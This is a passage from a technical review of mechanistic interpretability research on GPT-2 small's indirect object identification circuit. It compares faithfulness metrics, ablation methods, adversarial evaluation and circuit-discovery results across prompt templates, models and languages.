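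Other wordings may be harder for the model even under ranked-choice scoring. In the forum post *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't*, GPT-2 small preferred the IO in 95.4% of control prompts such as "Later, John and Mary went to Cedar Park. John gave a drink to". The prompts used eight templates and 16 pairs of names. The lower accuracy could come from the wording or from a few difficult name pairs. Running the original templates with the same 16 pairs would distinguish these explanations.

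### What the outputs leave open

These tests can find names and objects that deserve a closer look before a patching experiment, but they cannot identify the components responsible. If GPT-2 small predicts "Lisa" instead of "Katie", the S-inhibition heads may have failed to steer attention away from "Lisa". Alternatively, the name movers may have copied "Katie" correctly, but other parts of the model favored "Lisa" more strongly. Both would produce the same low logit difference. Checking whether the published circuit makes the same mistakes as the model requires running the circuit itself.

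Correct answers are just as ambiguous. Nainani and colleagues point out that when a model succeeds on a new kind of prompt, it may be using the same components in the same way, the same components in a different way, or different components altogether. A researcher has to intervene on the model's activations to tell these cases apart.

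## Testing the published circuit on changed prompts

To test the published circuit, a researcher runs its 26 heads as usual, ablates all other attention outputs, and compares the result with the full model's. If the prompts change but the circuit doesn't, a mismatch can show where the 2022 account stops applying. A mismatch can also come from the test itself, because the score depends on the formula used to calculate it and on the ablation method.

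### Three formulas for faithfulness

Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference, F(C) the circuit's, and F(∅) the average with the circuit's own heads ablated too. Published studies use three formulas:

- absolute gap = |F(M) − F(C)|
- ratio = F(C) / F(M)
- normalised score = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A perfect circuit has a gap of 0 and scores 1 on the other two. Suppose a dataset has only two prompts:

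| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Circuit | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| All heads ablated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gap is 0.5, the ratio is 3.0 / 3.5 = 86%, and the normalised score is 2.5 / 3.0 = 83%. These all look good because the circuit is too low by 2 on one prompt and too high by 1 on the other, and the errors partly cancel when averaged. Averaging the per-prompt ratios instead gives (67% + 200%) / 2 = 133%, which would suggest that the circuit does better than the model.

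Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness as the gap between the full model's logit difference and the circuit's, which was 0.46. Their 87% figure is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. Nainani and colleagues also use this ratio, although they sometimes call it normalised faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues subtract the baseline and give the 2022 circuit a score of 0.956 on ordinary IOI prompts.

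Differences in the prompts and the reference set are a more likely cause of the gap between 0.87 and 0.956 than the formula, which explains little of it. With every head ablated, nothing at END depends on the names in the prompt, so F(∅) should be close to zero if each name serves equally often as IO and subject. F(∅) would have to be about −7 for the formula to turn 0.87 into 0.956.

### Mentioning the IO again

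In the simple account of IOI, the model removes the name that occurs twice. If a prompt repeats both names, this rule leaves no answer. Researchers have built such prompts in several ways, and GPT-2 small still prefers the IO on average in each version, but the margin varies widely.

| Text added before the last clause | Logit difference without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about the IO, such as "Mary had a good day" (Wang and colleagues) | 3.55 | 1.23 |
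| The same sentence about the subject (Wang and colleagues) | 3.55 | 3.64 |
| DoubleIO: one more mention of the IO, such as "Mary was happy" (Nainani and colleagues) | 3.484 | 2.118 |
| TripleIO: two more mentions of the IO (Nainani and colleagues) | 3.484 | 1.227 |

With the added sentence about the indirect object, the model preferred the subject on 23.4% of Wang and colleagues' prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. The control, a sentence about the subject, lowered the share to 0.4%, so extra text alone does not cause the failures. However, this control also gives the model another sign that John is the repeated name. A sentence without names would have better isolated the effect of the extra text.

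Nainani and colleagues built 200 prompts of each kind by extending the original 15 templates. Two extra mentions of the IO in their prompts lower the logit difference about as much as one extra mention does in Wang and colleagues' prompts, so the wording must matter as well as the number of mentions. The TripleIO templates also add other material, such as a second mention of the object, and there is no matching control about the subject. Nainani and colleagues write that the model predicts the IO about 89% of the time on DoubleIO prompts. An average logit difference of 2.118 gives the same probability when only the two names compete, so the 89% may not be a count of successful prompts and should not be compared directly with the 23.4% failure rate.

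The order of the names strongly affects the model's logit difference on DoubleIO prompts, which is 2.829 when the IO comes first and 1.199 when the subject comes first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that head 2.2, a previous token head, favours whichever name comes first. Its attention to a name from the next token averages about 0.57 for the first name and 0.26 for the second. But the token after the first name is always "and", while the token after the second is usually a verb, so the head may just attend back more strongly from "and".

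The August 2026 forum experiment repeated the IO less conspicuously, by changing the place in its control prompts from "Cedar Park" to "Mary Park". Over 128 matched pairs, the logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.84. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the IO fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one prompt. The pairs reuse the same templates and names, so they are not independent.

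The duplicate token heads did detect the repetition. Their attention from the second "Mary" back to the first averaged between 0.53 and 0.57, compared with almost zero from "Cedar". The S-inhibition heads, however, mostly kept attending to S2. In Wang and colleagues' prompts with a whole sentence about the IO, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the IO's second mention. The model therefore probably suppresses a repeated name only if the S-inhibition heads also read from its second mention. Neither experiment tested this by patching. A direct test would be to stop the S-inhibition heads from attending to the IO's second mention in the added-sentence prompts and check whether the logit difference returns to about 3.5.

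These prompts also help separate the rules that fit every original template. A model that only outputs the name that occurs once would not favor the IO on DoubleIO prompts. A model that avoids the subject of the last clause, or one that avoids the most recent name, would still get the right answer. The subject of the last clause is the most recent name in all these prompts, so they can't separate those two rules.

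### S2 hacking

The published circuit barely reacts to the extra mentions. Nainani and colleagues ran it on the same prompts without changing it:

| Prompts | Model | Circuit | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.365 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 0.604 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 1.947 | 2.59 |

The circuit outperforms the model on both new kinds of prompt. A circuit is supposed to explain the model, including its weaknesses, so a ratio of 2.59 is a failure.

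Nainani and colleagues call the cause S2 hacking. The 2022 circuit specifies positions as well as heads, and it includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2. The scoring code replaces their outputs everywhere else with averages from p_ABC, where no name repeats. On a DoubleIO prompt about John and Mary, this has the following effect:

1. In the full model, the duplicate token heads detect the second "John" at S2 and the second "Mary" at her own second mention, called IO2.
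2. The S-inhibition heads at END can read from both positions. Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between them.
3. In the circuit, the ablation erases the information at IO2 that "Mary" has occurred before. Head 8.6 now gives S2 more than twice as much attention as IO2.
4. The name movers receive a clear signal to avoid "John", so they copy "Mary".

The position labels reveal the answer to the circuit. A script can find S2 in an ordinary prompt by looking for the repeated name, but in a DoubleIO prompt two names repeat, and labelling one of them S2 requires knowing who gives the drink. The researcher supplies that knowledge through the labels, and the ablation passes it on to the circuit.

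The other S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10, favour S2 even when nothing has been ablated, which helps explain why the full model still tends to get these prompts right. Nainani and colleagues also found that duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 attend more to the subject in the circuit than in the full model. The duplicate token heads in layer 0 behave almost identically in both.

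The attention patterns alone are weak evidence for this explanation. Nainani and colleagues also tested it by restoring the missing inputs. When they reconnected IO2 to the three duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads, the circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO prompts fell from 2.722 to 1.621. Reconnecting only the first mention of the IO had little effect.

### What the overlap figures establish

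Restoring these inputs produces a larger circuit for each kind of prompt. Nainani and colleagues compare these circuits with the original:

| | Ordinary IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Connections | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Overlap in heads | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Overlap in connections | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Circuit / model | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The overlap in connections is 110/120 and 110/130. The comparison started from the original circuit and only added to it, so every original head and connection had to remain. The percentages therefore measure how much was added and cannot show that an independent search would find the same circuit.

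Path patching gives better evidence that GPT-2 small solves the new prompts with largely the same heads. Nainani and colleagues used it to measure the effects of all 144 heads on these prompts, and the original name movers and S-inhibition heads again had the largest effects in their roles.

The 100% overlap in heads also depends on ignoring positions. Wang and colleagues define a node as a head at a particular position. If each of the five reconnected heads counts as a new node at its new position, the DoubleIO circuit has 31 nodes and the overlap falls to 26 / 31, or 84%. The larger circuit isn't much closer to the model on DoubleIO prompts. Its absolute gap is 0.497, compared with 0.604 for the original circuit, and it is now too weak instead of too strong. On TripleIO prompts, the gap shrinks much more, from 1.947 to 0.253.

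### How the ablation method changes the score

S2 hacking depends on unusual prompts, but the ablation method also affects the circuit's score on ordinary ones. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored the 2022 circuit while changing one methodological choice at a time.

| Change in method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | higher |
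| Insert activations from a single p_ABC prompt instead of an average | lower |
| Ignore token positions instead of following the circuit's | lower |
| Average over a larger p_ABC set | higher |
| Test on BABA instead of ABBA prompts | higher |
| Average the ratios of single prompts instead of dividing the averages | higher |

The effect of using a single p_ABC prompt was statistically clear only when Miller and colleagues ablated whole heads. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the circuit's normalised score falls from 0.956 with averages to 0.644 with single prompts, which gives an idea of the effect's size. But their single prompts could also have a different place and object, which may account for part of the fall.

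The result for connections is a bigger problem for the 2022 account. Wang and colleagues describe which heads send information to which others and at which positions, but they tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections at specific positions matches their description better, and it gives a median ratio well above 100%.

Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating connections when the circuit is described by connections, and following its token positions when it specifies them. Other choices depend on what the circuit is meant to explain. Setting activations to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit must include the heads that supply this information to pass the test. A circuit tested with mean ablation over p_ABC can pass without those heads.

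Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that they know implements a particular program. One connection carries only position information, which is the same for every input. It belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation, but not when its value is replaced with the value from another input. Two different circuits for the same prompts can therefore both be correct.

Ratios vary widely between individual prompts even with a fixed method. The middle half of the ratios spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few ratios reach tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes are likely when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, since the ratio divides by it. A dataset with many difficult name pairs will have more of these extremes. Using the absolute gap on each prompt avoids this problem.

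### The prompts on which the circuit does worst

The average can be good even when errors on particular prompts are large, as in the two-prompt example. To look for such errors, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compared the model and the circuit on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). Each corrupted prompt had three unrelated names and supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit.

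They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which covers all possible next tokens and not just the two names:

KL = Σ P_model(token) × log(P_model(token) / P_circuit(token))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. A value of 0.7 means that, on a geometric average, the model gives its likely tokens about twice the probability that the circuit does.

| Corrupted prompt | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
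|---|---|---|---|
| Same place and object as the clean prompt | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Any place and object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Allowing a different place and object makes the average almost nine times as large. According to the 2022 account, neither should matter for choosing the name, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider the free pairing a fair test.

The worst pairs suggest that the test partly measures whether the circuit predicts a name at all, which the 2022 account never claimed to explain. For "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top answer is "Tiffany" and the circuit's is "them". With the place and object held fixed, the failures are stronger evidence against that account. In one prompt, Jacob gives a necklace after he and Stephen have fun at the house. The model chooses "Stephen", but the circuit chooses "Jacob" by a wide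 margin.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that "kiss" and "necklace" often appear in the worst cases, and suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. A breakdown of all the pairs by object also gives these two especially high values. They did not test the cause, and the dataset has only eight objects. Other patterns in their lists deserve the same attention:

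- In all ten of the worst free pairs, the IO has a typically female name and the corrupted prompt has only typically male names.
- Five of those ten pairs share the same corrupted prompt.
- All ten of the worst pairs with the place and object held fixed use the wording "had a lot of fun at the", and all name the IO first.

A follow-up could change only the object, the gender of the names or the wording, and keep the rest of each pair fixed.

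A reliable estimate of bad cases needs fewer than a million prompt pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent pairs are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. The million pairs they used are not independent, because they combine 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones. There is no similar guarantee for the maximum, since the sample could miss a rare pair of names.

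### Whether the circuit makes the model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the 2022 circuit on prompts where GPT-2 small itself chooses the wrong name. They generated 100,000 test prompts from the 15 templates in both orders, and the model preferred the subject on 884 of them. They scored the circuit on all of these errors and on 10,000 of the prompts that the model got right. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the correct answers but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors, giving the right name on the others.

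Ordinary averages cannot show this because the model rarely makes errors. A rule that always chose the IO would agree with the model on 99.1% of the 100,000 prompts but reproduce none of its errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two kinds of agreement separately.

Under mean ablation, the circuit agrees with the model's errors much less often than with its correct answers. Small margins between the two names, which any small change could reverse, explain little of this gap. Zhang and colleagues matched 805 of the errors with correct answers that had nearly the same margin, and the circuit still agreed with 94.9% of the matched correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors. With activations from single p_ABC prompts, the circuit reproduced 40.0% of the matched errors, but its agreement on the matched correct answers fell to 71.3%.

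In a separate test set of 26,000 prompts, adding the 63 combinations of head and position rule described earlier allowed the circuit to reproduce 137 more of the model's 225 errors, but lost agreement on 106 correct answers. Two comparisons suggest that the particular additions matter. The chosen extension reproduced 75.1% of the errors, while random extensions with a similar structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3%. Raising the subject's logit by a fixed amount reproduced only 20.4%, while losing agreement on the same number of correct answers.

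Zhang and colleagues traced most of the recovered errors to information about the object. In one prompt, Courtney gives a bone and the model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". They changed the object to "snack", but only in the information that the restored heads read from the object's position. This corrected the answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object apparently affects how strongly the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the subject.

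The 2022 circuit does not account for this effect because it includes no head that reads from the object's position. The result makes it more plausible that objects contribute to the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, although it does not show that romance is the relevant property. A second, smaller effect involves five heads in layer 0 that change how later heads recognise the IO. Patching the resulting change into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

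**Splitting the data by name pair.** Zhang and colleagues chose the extension with 60,000 other prompts, which they divided by unordered pair of names:

| Part | Prompts | Model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 42,584 | 463 |
| Validation | 17,416 | 177 |

If one prompt about Lisa and Katie is in the training part, so are all the others about them, whichever name is the IO. Pairs are kept together because the model's errors cluster in certain pairs. A random split would put prompts about the same difficult pair in both parts, and an extension fitted to that pair would seem to work on new data.

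The split between training and validation is a weaker test than using new names. Lisa can appear with Katie in training and with Michelle in validation, so a preference for "Lisa" can carry over. Both parts also use the same objects and templates, even though the object influenced many of the errors. On another 5,200 prompts, the extension's agreement on correct answers was 0.85 percentage points below the original circuit's. Zhang and colleagues had set a limit of 0.5 points when choosing the extension, so it lowers agreement somewhat more than the first test suggested.

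## Searching for the circuit again on other templates

The tests so far keep the 2022 circuit fixed and change the prompts. They can show that the circuit fails on new prompts, but not what a search on those prompts would have found. To learn that, a researcher runs the same search separately on each set of prompts and compares the resulting circuits by overlap and transfer. Overlap is the share of connections that two circuits have in common. Transfer is how well a circuit found on one set reproduces the model's behaviour on the other. Both measures are needed because a model can contain spare parts, such as the backup name movers, so two circuits can work equally well with different connections.

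### One circuit per dataset

Most of these studies search with edge attribution, the gradient-based estimate of each connection's effect that Haklay and colleagues also used. EAP-IG, a common version, calculates the gradient at several points between the two prompts' activations and averages the results, which makes the estimate more reliable. The search then averages each connection's score s over all n prompts and keeps the connections that rank highest:

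average score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Because of this average, one dataset always gives one circuit, even if the model handles its prompts in different ways. Suppose 300 prompts depend on connection a, another 300 depend on connection b, and all 600 make some use of c:

| Connection | First 300 prompts | Last 300 prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| b | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

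A circuit of two connections would contain a and b, which no single prompt uses together, and leave out c, which every prompt uses.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing IOI prompts with prompts in which GPT-2 small has to continue a repeated list of names. The scores are normalised faithfulness, with the corrupted run as the baseline.

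| Circuit found on | Score on IOI | Score on lists |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Lists | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, yet the mixed circuit performs as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 39% appear only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the list circuit, 27% in both and 2% in neither. A good score therefore doesn't show that a dataset contains only one mechanism. With a simpler form of edge attribution, this pattern did not hold for two of nine task pairs, so mixing is a risk but doesn't always happen.

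*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those that barely affect the output. Its IOI prompts came from a single template. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) used those prompts and a second set with 30 templates, probably 15 wordings in both orders. Its method uses gradient descent to learn which connections to remove. The method's clearest advantage over ACDC came on the 30-template set, where it needed fewer than half as many connections for a similar score. This comparison of search methods doesn't show whether separate searches on the 30 templates would find the same circuit.

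### Seven versions of IOI

Rai and colleagues ran separate searches on seven versions of IOI in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each version had 600 prompts for finding the circuit and 200 for testing it, and each circuit kept the top 5% of the model's connections.

| Version | Example | Answer | GPT-2 small's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | Mary and John … John gave a drink to | Mary | 98.8% |
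| BABA | John and Mary … John gave a drink to | Mary | 99.6% |
| 2-person | ABBA and BABA pooled | Mary | – |
| 3-person | Mary, John, and Sam … John and Mary gave a drink to | Sam | 60.8% |
| Filler | Mary and John … Mary was talking on the phone. John gave a drink to | Mary | 68.4% |
| Passive | Mary and John … John was given drink by | Mary | 94.8% |
| Letters | Person X and Person Y … Person X gave a drink to Person | Y | 99.8% |

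All the examples open with the same trip to the store, and the versions change the names, their order or the last part of the prompt rather than using the 15 original wordings. The results therefore don't show whether a circuit found on "After" sentences also works on "Friends" sentences.

Some versions also make changes that their labels don't describe. The passive version reverses who gives and who receives, although it is meant to preserve these roles. Mary is the answer in both versions, but she receives the drink in "John gave a drink to Mary" and gives it in "John was given a drink by Mary". In the letters version, the prompt ends with "Person" instead of "to", and each of the three earlier occurrences of "Person" comes just before a letter. An induction head at END could therefore attend directly to the candidate answers, which isn't possible in a prompt with ordinary names.

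Rai and colleagues compared only versions that differ in one respect, which gives seven pairs in each model and 21 in total. Transfer fails if a borrowed circuit scores lower than the circuit found on the test version itself, by more than a noise limit. The table shows which circuit of each pair works on both versions:

| Pair | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-person, 3-person | 3-person | 3-person | 3-person |
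| 2-person, filler | 2-person | both | filler |
| 3-person, filler | 3-person | 3-person | neither |
| ABBA, BABA | BABA | both | BABA |
| ABBA, passive | ABBA | passive | both |
| BABA, passive | BABA | passive | BABA |
| 2-person, letters | neither | neither | neither |

Three pairs transfer both ways, 14 transfer one way, and four transfer neither way. Three of those four pairs involve letters, and the fourth is 3-person and filler prompts in Llama.

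Rai and colleagues treat only the complete failures as strong evidence of different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. A 3-person circuit may work on 2-person prompts because the harder task needs everything the easier one does and more. But a circuit found on one version of the prompts can also pass on another because the second version's own circuit performs poorly. In GPT-2 small, the ABBA circuit passes on passive prompts with a score of only 0.49 because the passive circuit itself scores only 0.52.

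In GPT-2 small, the BABA circuit scores 0.89 on filler prompts and 0.85 on passive prompts, while the circuits found on those prompts score 0.56 and 0.52. In both cases, the search missed a better circuit of the same size, so some of the differences between versions must come from the search rather than the model.

The BABA circuit also scores 0.77 on letters, close to the letters circuit's 0.83, while the pooled 2-person circuit scores 0.56. So the complete failure to transfer between names and letters in GPT-2 small depends partly on which name circuit represents ordinary IOI. The letters circuit still transfers poorly to names, scoring 0.62 on BABA prompts, where the BABA circuit scores 0.85.

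**Pooling the two orders.** The scores for name order in GPT-2 small show a further problem:

| Circuit found on | Score on ABBA | Score on BABA | Score on both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Both pooled | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The pooled circuit does worse on ABBA prompts than either single-order circuit, but this isn't visible in its overall score of 0.73. For all seven circuits, the score on the pooled set is within 0.03 of the score on BABA alone, so the pooled score gives almost no information about ABBA. This may be because the gap between the full model and the corrupted run is much larger for BABA, since each order in an even mixture is weighted by that gap. The pooled test set could also contain few ABBA prompts.

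In these experiments, the corrupted prompts replace S2 with a third name or, in 3-person prompts, replace both subjects in the last clause. Earlier tokens are the same in both runs, so the comparison covers only what the model does from the repeated name onwards. The search therefore can't find the work of the previous token heads in any of the versions, and leaving those heads' work out doesn't lower a circuit's score.

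### How much of the difference is chance

Two searches on the same kind of prompt don't return the same circuit either. Rai and colleagues split the prompts of one version into two halves, ran the search on each, and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

The circuits found on the two halves had a J of 0.580. When two circuits are the same size, the share of one circuit's connections that also appear in the other is 2J / (1 + J), which is 73% here. The other 27% differed even though both halves used the same kind of prompt. Two random sets of connections of the same size would have a J of 0.026 and share about 5%.

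The four complete failures look like this, with shortfalls and noise limits in hundredths of the faithfulness score:

| Pair | First circuit on second version | Second circuit on first version | Noise limit | J | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: 2-person, letters | 27.0 | 12.7 | 4.0 | 0.30 | 46% |
| Llama: 2-person, letters | 14.2 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 0.38 | 55% |
| Qwen: 2-person, letters | 7.8 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 0.39 | 56% |
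| Llama: 3-person, filler | 6.4 | 24.2 | 4.7 | 0.47 | 64% |

The overlap for letters is well below the 73% that two halves of one version share, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The evidence of a real difference is weaker for 3-person and filler prompts, because their overlap is closer to 73% and one of their shortfalls is only 1.7 points above the limit.

The figure of 0.580 is a rough guide, because each half presumably had 300 prompts and circuits from the full 600 should be more stable. In the comparison of name order and voice, some IOI circuits overlap by as much as 0.86 even though they come from different sets. Overlap is also a poor guide to transfer. Across all 136 pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, including other tasks, the median J was 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither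 way.

The noise limits account for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the 600 prompts used in the search, because they were calculated with the circuit fixed. To set them, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of the 200 test prompts, scored the circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. Each limit is the 95th percentile of the differences between the two scores. A shortfall of 27 points would probably remain if the search were repeated on new prompts, but one of 6 or 8 points might not.

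A fairer test would repeat the search on several separate samples of each version. If circuits from the same version differ almost as much as circuits from different versions, the template has little effect. This repetition matters because Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found across a range of models and tasks that the structure of EAP-IG circuits can vary greatly.

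The search method also affects the results. Rai and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 small experiment with a slower method that patches each connection directly instead of estimating its effect from gradients. Three results stayed the same. The BABA circuit worked on ABBA prompts but the ABBA circuit didn't work on BABA prompts, the 3-person circuit worked on 2-person prompts but not the reverse, and the name and letter circuits failed on each other's prompts. Two results changed. The 2-person and filler circuits now worked on each other's prompts, while the ABBA and passive circuits now fell far short on each other's prompts.

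### One circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging altogether by tracing a circuit for every prompt separately. Their method, ACC++, needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. It works backwards from the answer:

1. Find the heads and MLPs whose outputs directly affect the logit of the right answer.
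2. For each head, find the pairs of tokens between which it attends strongly. Split the vector that the head reads into contributions from earlier components, and split each contribution into the separate directions to which the head's attention responds.
3. Remove these contributions, starting with the most influential, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. For the English prompts, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight that each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. The removed contributions join the circuit.
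4. Repeat for the heads that produced them, until there are none left to trace.

The result records which components communicate and the direction they communicate along, which Franco and colleagues call a signal. Two prompts can therefore involve the same two heads and still have different circuits. The method doesn't trace what caused an MLP's output, so part of the computation stays unexplained.

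The dataset had 3,000 prompts, with 100 for each of the 15 original wordings in each name order. Franco and colleagues traced only the prompts that each model answered correctly. They then calculated the distance between every two circuits as 1 − J, this time counting combinations of a connection and a direction. If two circuits have 150 combinations each and share 100, J is 100/200 and the distance is 0.5. They grouped the circuits by average linkage, which starts with every circuit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. This procedure doesn't use the template labels, so any match with the templates comes from the circuits.

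The three models gave different results:

| Model | How the circuits group |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | cleanly by name order, with no clear groups by wording |
| Pythia-160M, a model of similar size | mainly by wording, with little sign of name order |
| Gemma-2 2B | a weak tendency to separate by name order, with several groups that mix orders and wordings |

This design handles chance better than a comparison of two averaged circuits, because using 100 prompts for each combination shows the ordinary variation between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the two orders separate despite that variation. The result also suggests that a circuit found in GPT-2 small on one wording should carry over to the other 14 in the same order, though assuming this would be riskier for Pythia-160M.

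The separation is weaker when the comparison counts only connections, and weaker still when it counts only heads and MLPs. Much of the difference therefore lies in the signals. Franco and colleagues compared the signals that each head receives in the most typical circuit from each of GPT-2 small's two groups. Head 5.9 received almost the same signals in both circuits, but the signals that head 9.9, a name mover, received at END pointed in partly opposite directions.

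In the typical BABA prompt, four heads mark the IO as what an automatic description calls the second item in a parallel pair, and head 9.9 detects that mark. The mark closely resembles the consecutive entity feature that Ge and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders, and the agreement between two different methods makes both accounts more credible. In the typical ABBA prompt, the IO comes first, so the mark can't apply, and head 9.9 uses more general cues about sentence structure. However, a language model wrote the descriptions, and the two typical prompts differ in wording as well as name order.

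Rai and colleagues found a similar split when they grouped prompts by their edge attribution scores. In GPT-2 small, most ABBA prompts fell into one group, most BABA prompts fell into another, and passive prompts were spread over all three. In Qwen2.5-7B, ABBA and BABA prompts shared a group, which fits the finding that their circuits transfer in both directions in that model. Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the number of prompt versions, so the method did not determine that number from the data.

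A model can choose the name in the same way across different groups. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues compared typical prompts about people "working at" and "commuting to" a place. The circuits were very similar, but the "commuting" circuit had an extra step in which head 4.5 marks the second "to" as a word that comes before a noun phrase, probably because the model has to distinguish the "to" before the recipient from the "to" before the place. If other wordings differ in the same way, Pythia's groups may reflect small adjustments for particular words, with the main steps unchanged.

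### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues also translated four templates into Spanish, French and Portuguese, with names suited to each language. Including the English versions, they used 25 prompts for each combination of template, language and name order, 800 in total. They traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model, and in Gemma-2 2B.

In both models, the prompts mostly used the same heads and MLPs regardless of language, but the signals differed. The mGPT circuits grouped first by name order, then by language within each order. The Gemma circuits grouped by language but not by name order. Gemma's English circuits similarly showed no clean split between ABBA and BABA.

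More closely related languages had more similar circuits. Franco and colleagues compared the average distance between circuits with published measures of how far apart the languages are:

| Model | Correlation with distance in syntax | Correlation with distance in ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Four languages give only six pairs, and each language appears in three of them, so the pairs aren't independent. In Gemma, four other measures of distance, including geography and sounds, showed no significant correlation. The prompts are also more alike in related languages, though the Spanish templates put an extra pronoun, "le", before the verb and the Portuguese ones don't. The correlations could come from these similarities and differences in wording as well as from anything deeper in the models.

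### Whether this conflicts with the DoubleIO result

Nainani and colleagues reported that their DoubleIO circuit shares all its heads and 92% of its connections with the original. Rai and colleagues found far less overlap between their circuits for related prompts. In GPT-2 small, the J between any two of their 2-person, 3-person and filler circuits ranges from 0.52 to 0.57. Their filler version is in effect DoubleIO, because "Mary was talking on the phone" mentions the IO a second time.

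Most of this gap comes from how each circuit was built. Nainani and colleagues only added connections to the original circuit, whereas Rai and colleagues started each search from scratch. Two such searches on the same version produce circuits with a J of only 0.580, so an overlap of 0.52 to 0.57 is almost as high as we could expect if the mechanisms were identical.

The circuits also differ greatly in size. Rai and colleagues count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, so their 5% is about 1,625 connections, compared with 110 in the original circuit. Many of the 1,625 presumably matter little, and small changes in the sample can easily reorder connections with similarly low scores. The overlap among the most important connections could be much higher.

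Testing each circuit on the other template gives a more direct answer, and the results mostly support Nainani and colleagues. In GPT-2 small, the 2-person circuit scores 0.61 on filler prompts, slightly above the filler circuit's 0.56. The filler circuit does worse on 2-person prompts, scoring 0.55 compared with the 2-person circuit's 0.73. But when Rai and colleagues patched connections directly, all four scores were between 0.92 and 0.95. The original mechanism therefore seems to carry over to prompts that mention the IO twice.

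S2 hacking, in which the ablation erased the evidence that the IO repeats, also doesn't affect these scores. In the filler prompts, the IO repeats before S2, and the corrupted prompt leaves everything before S2 unchanged. The evidence therefore remains in every circuit, and neither circuit gains an unfair advantage from the researcher's labels.

Two prompts can use exactly the same heads even when those heads receive very different signals, as head 9.9 does in ABBA and BABA prompts. Single-prompt circuits show this difference, which neither overlap figure measures. If tracing DoubleIO prompts one by one showed that their circuits fall into the same two groups as ordinary prompts, repeating the IO would affect GPT-2 small's computation less than changing the order of the names. A separate DoubleIO group would mean that the shared heads work partly differently when both names repeat.

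## Other checkpoints, model sizes and training runs

A new model often has its own tokenizer, its own convention for the start-of-text marker and its own way of representing position. A name that is one token in GPT-2 may be two in another model, so names need filtering again. Whether the prompt should include the start-of-text marker depends on how the developers trained the model. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream, whereas Pythia and Llama rotate each head's queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. A position signal may therefore take a different form in Pythia and Llama, even if the heads perform the same function.

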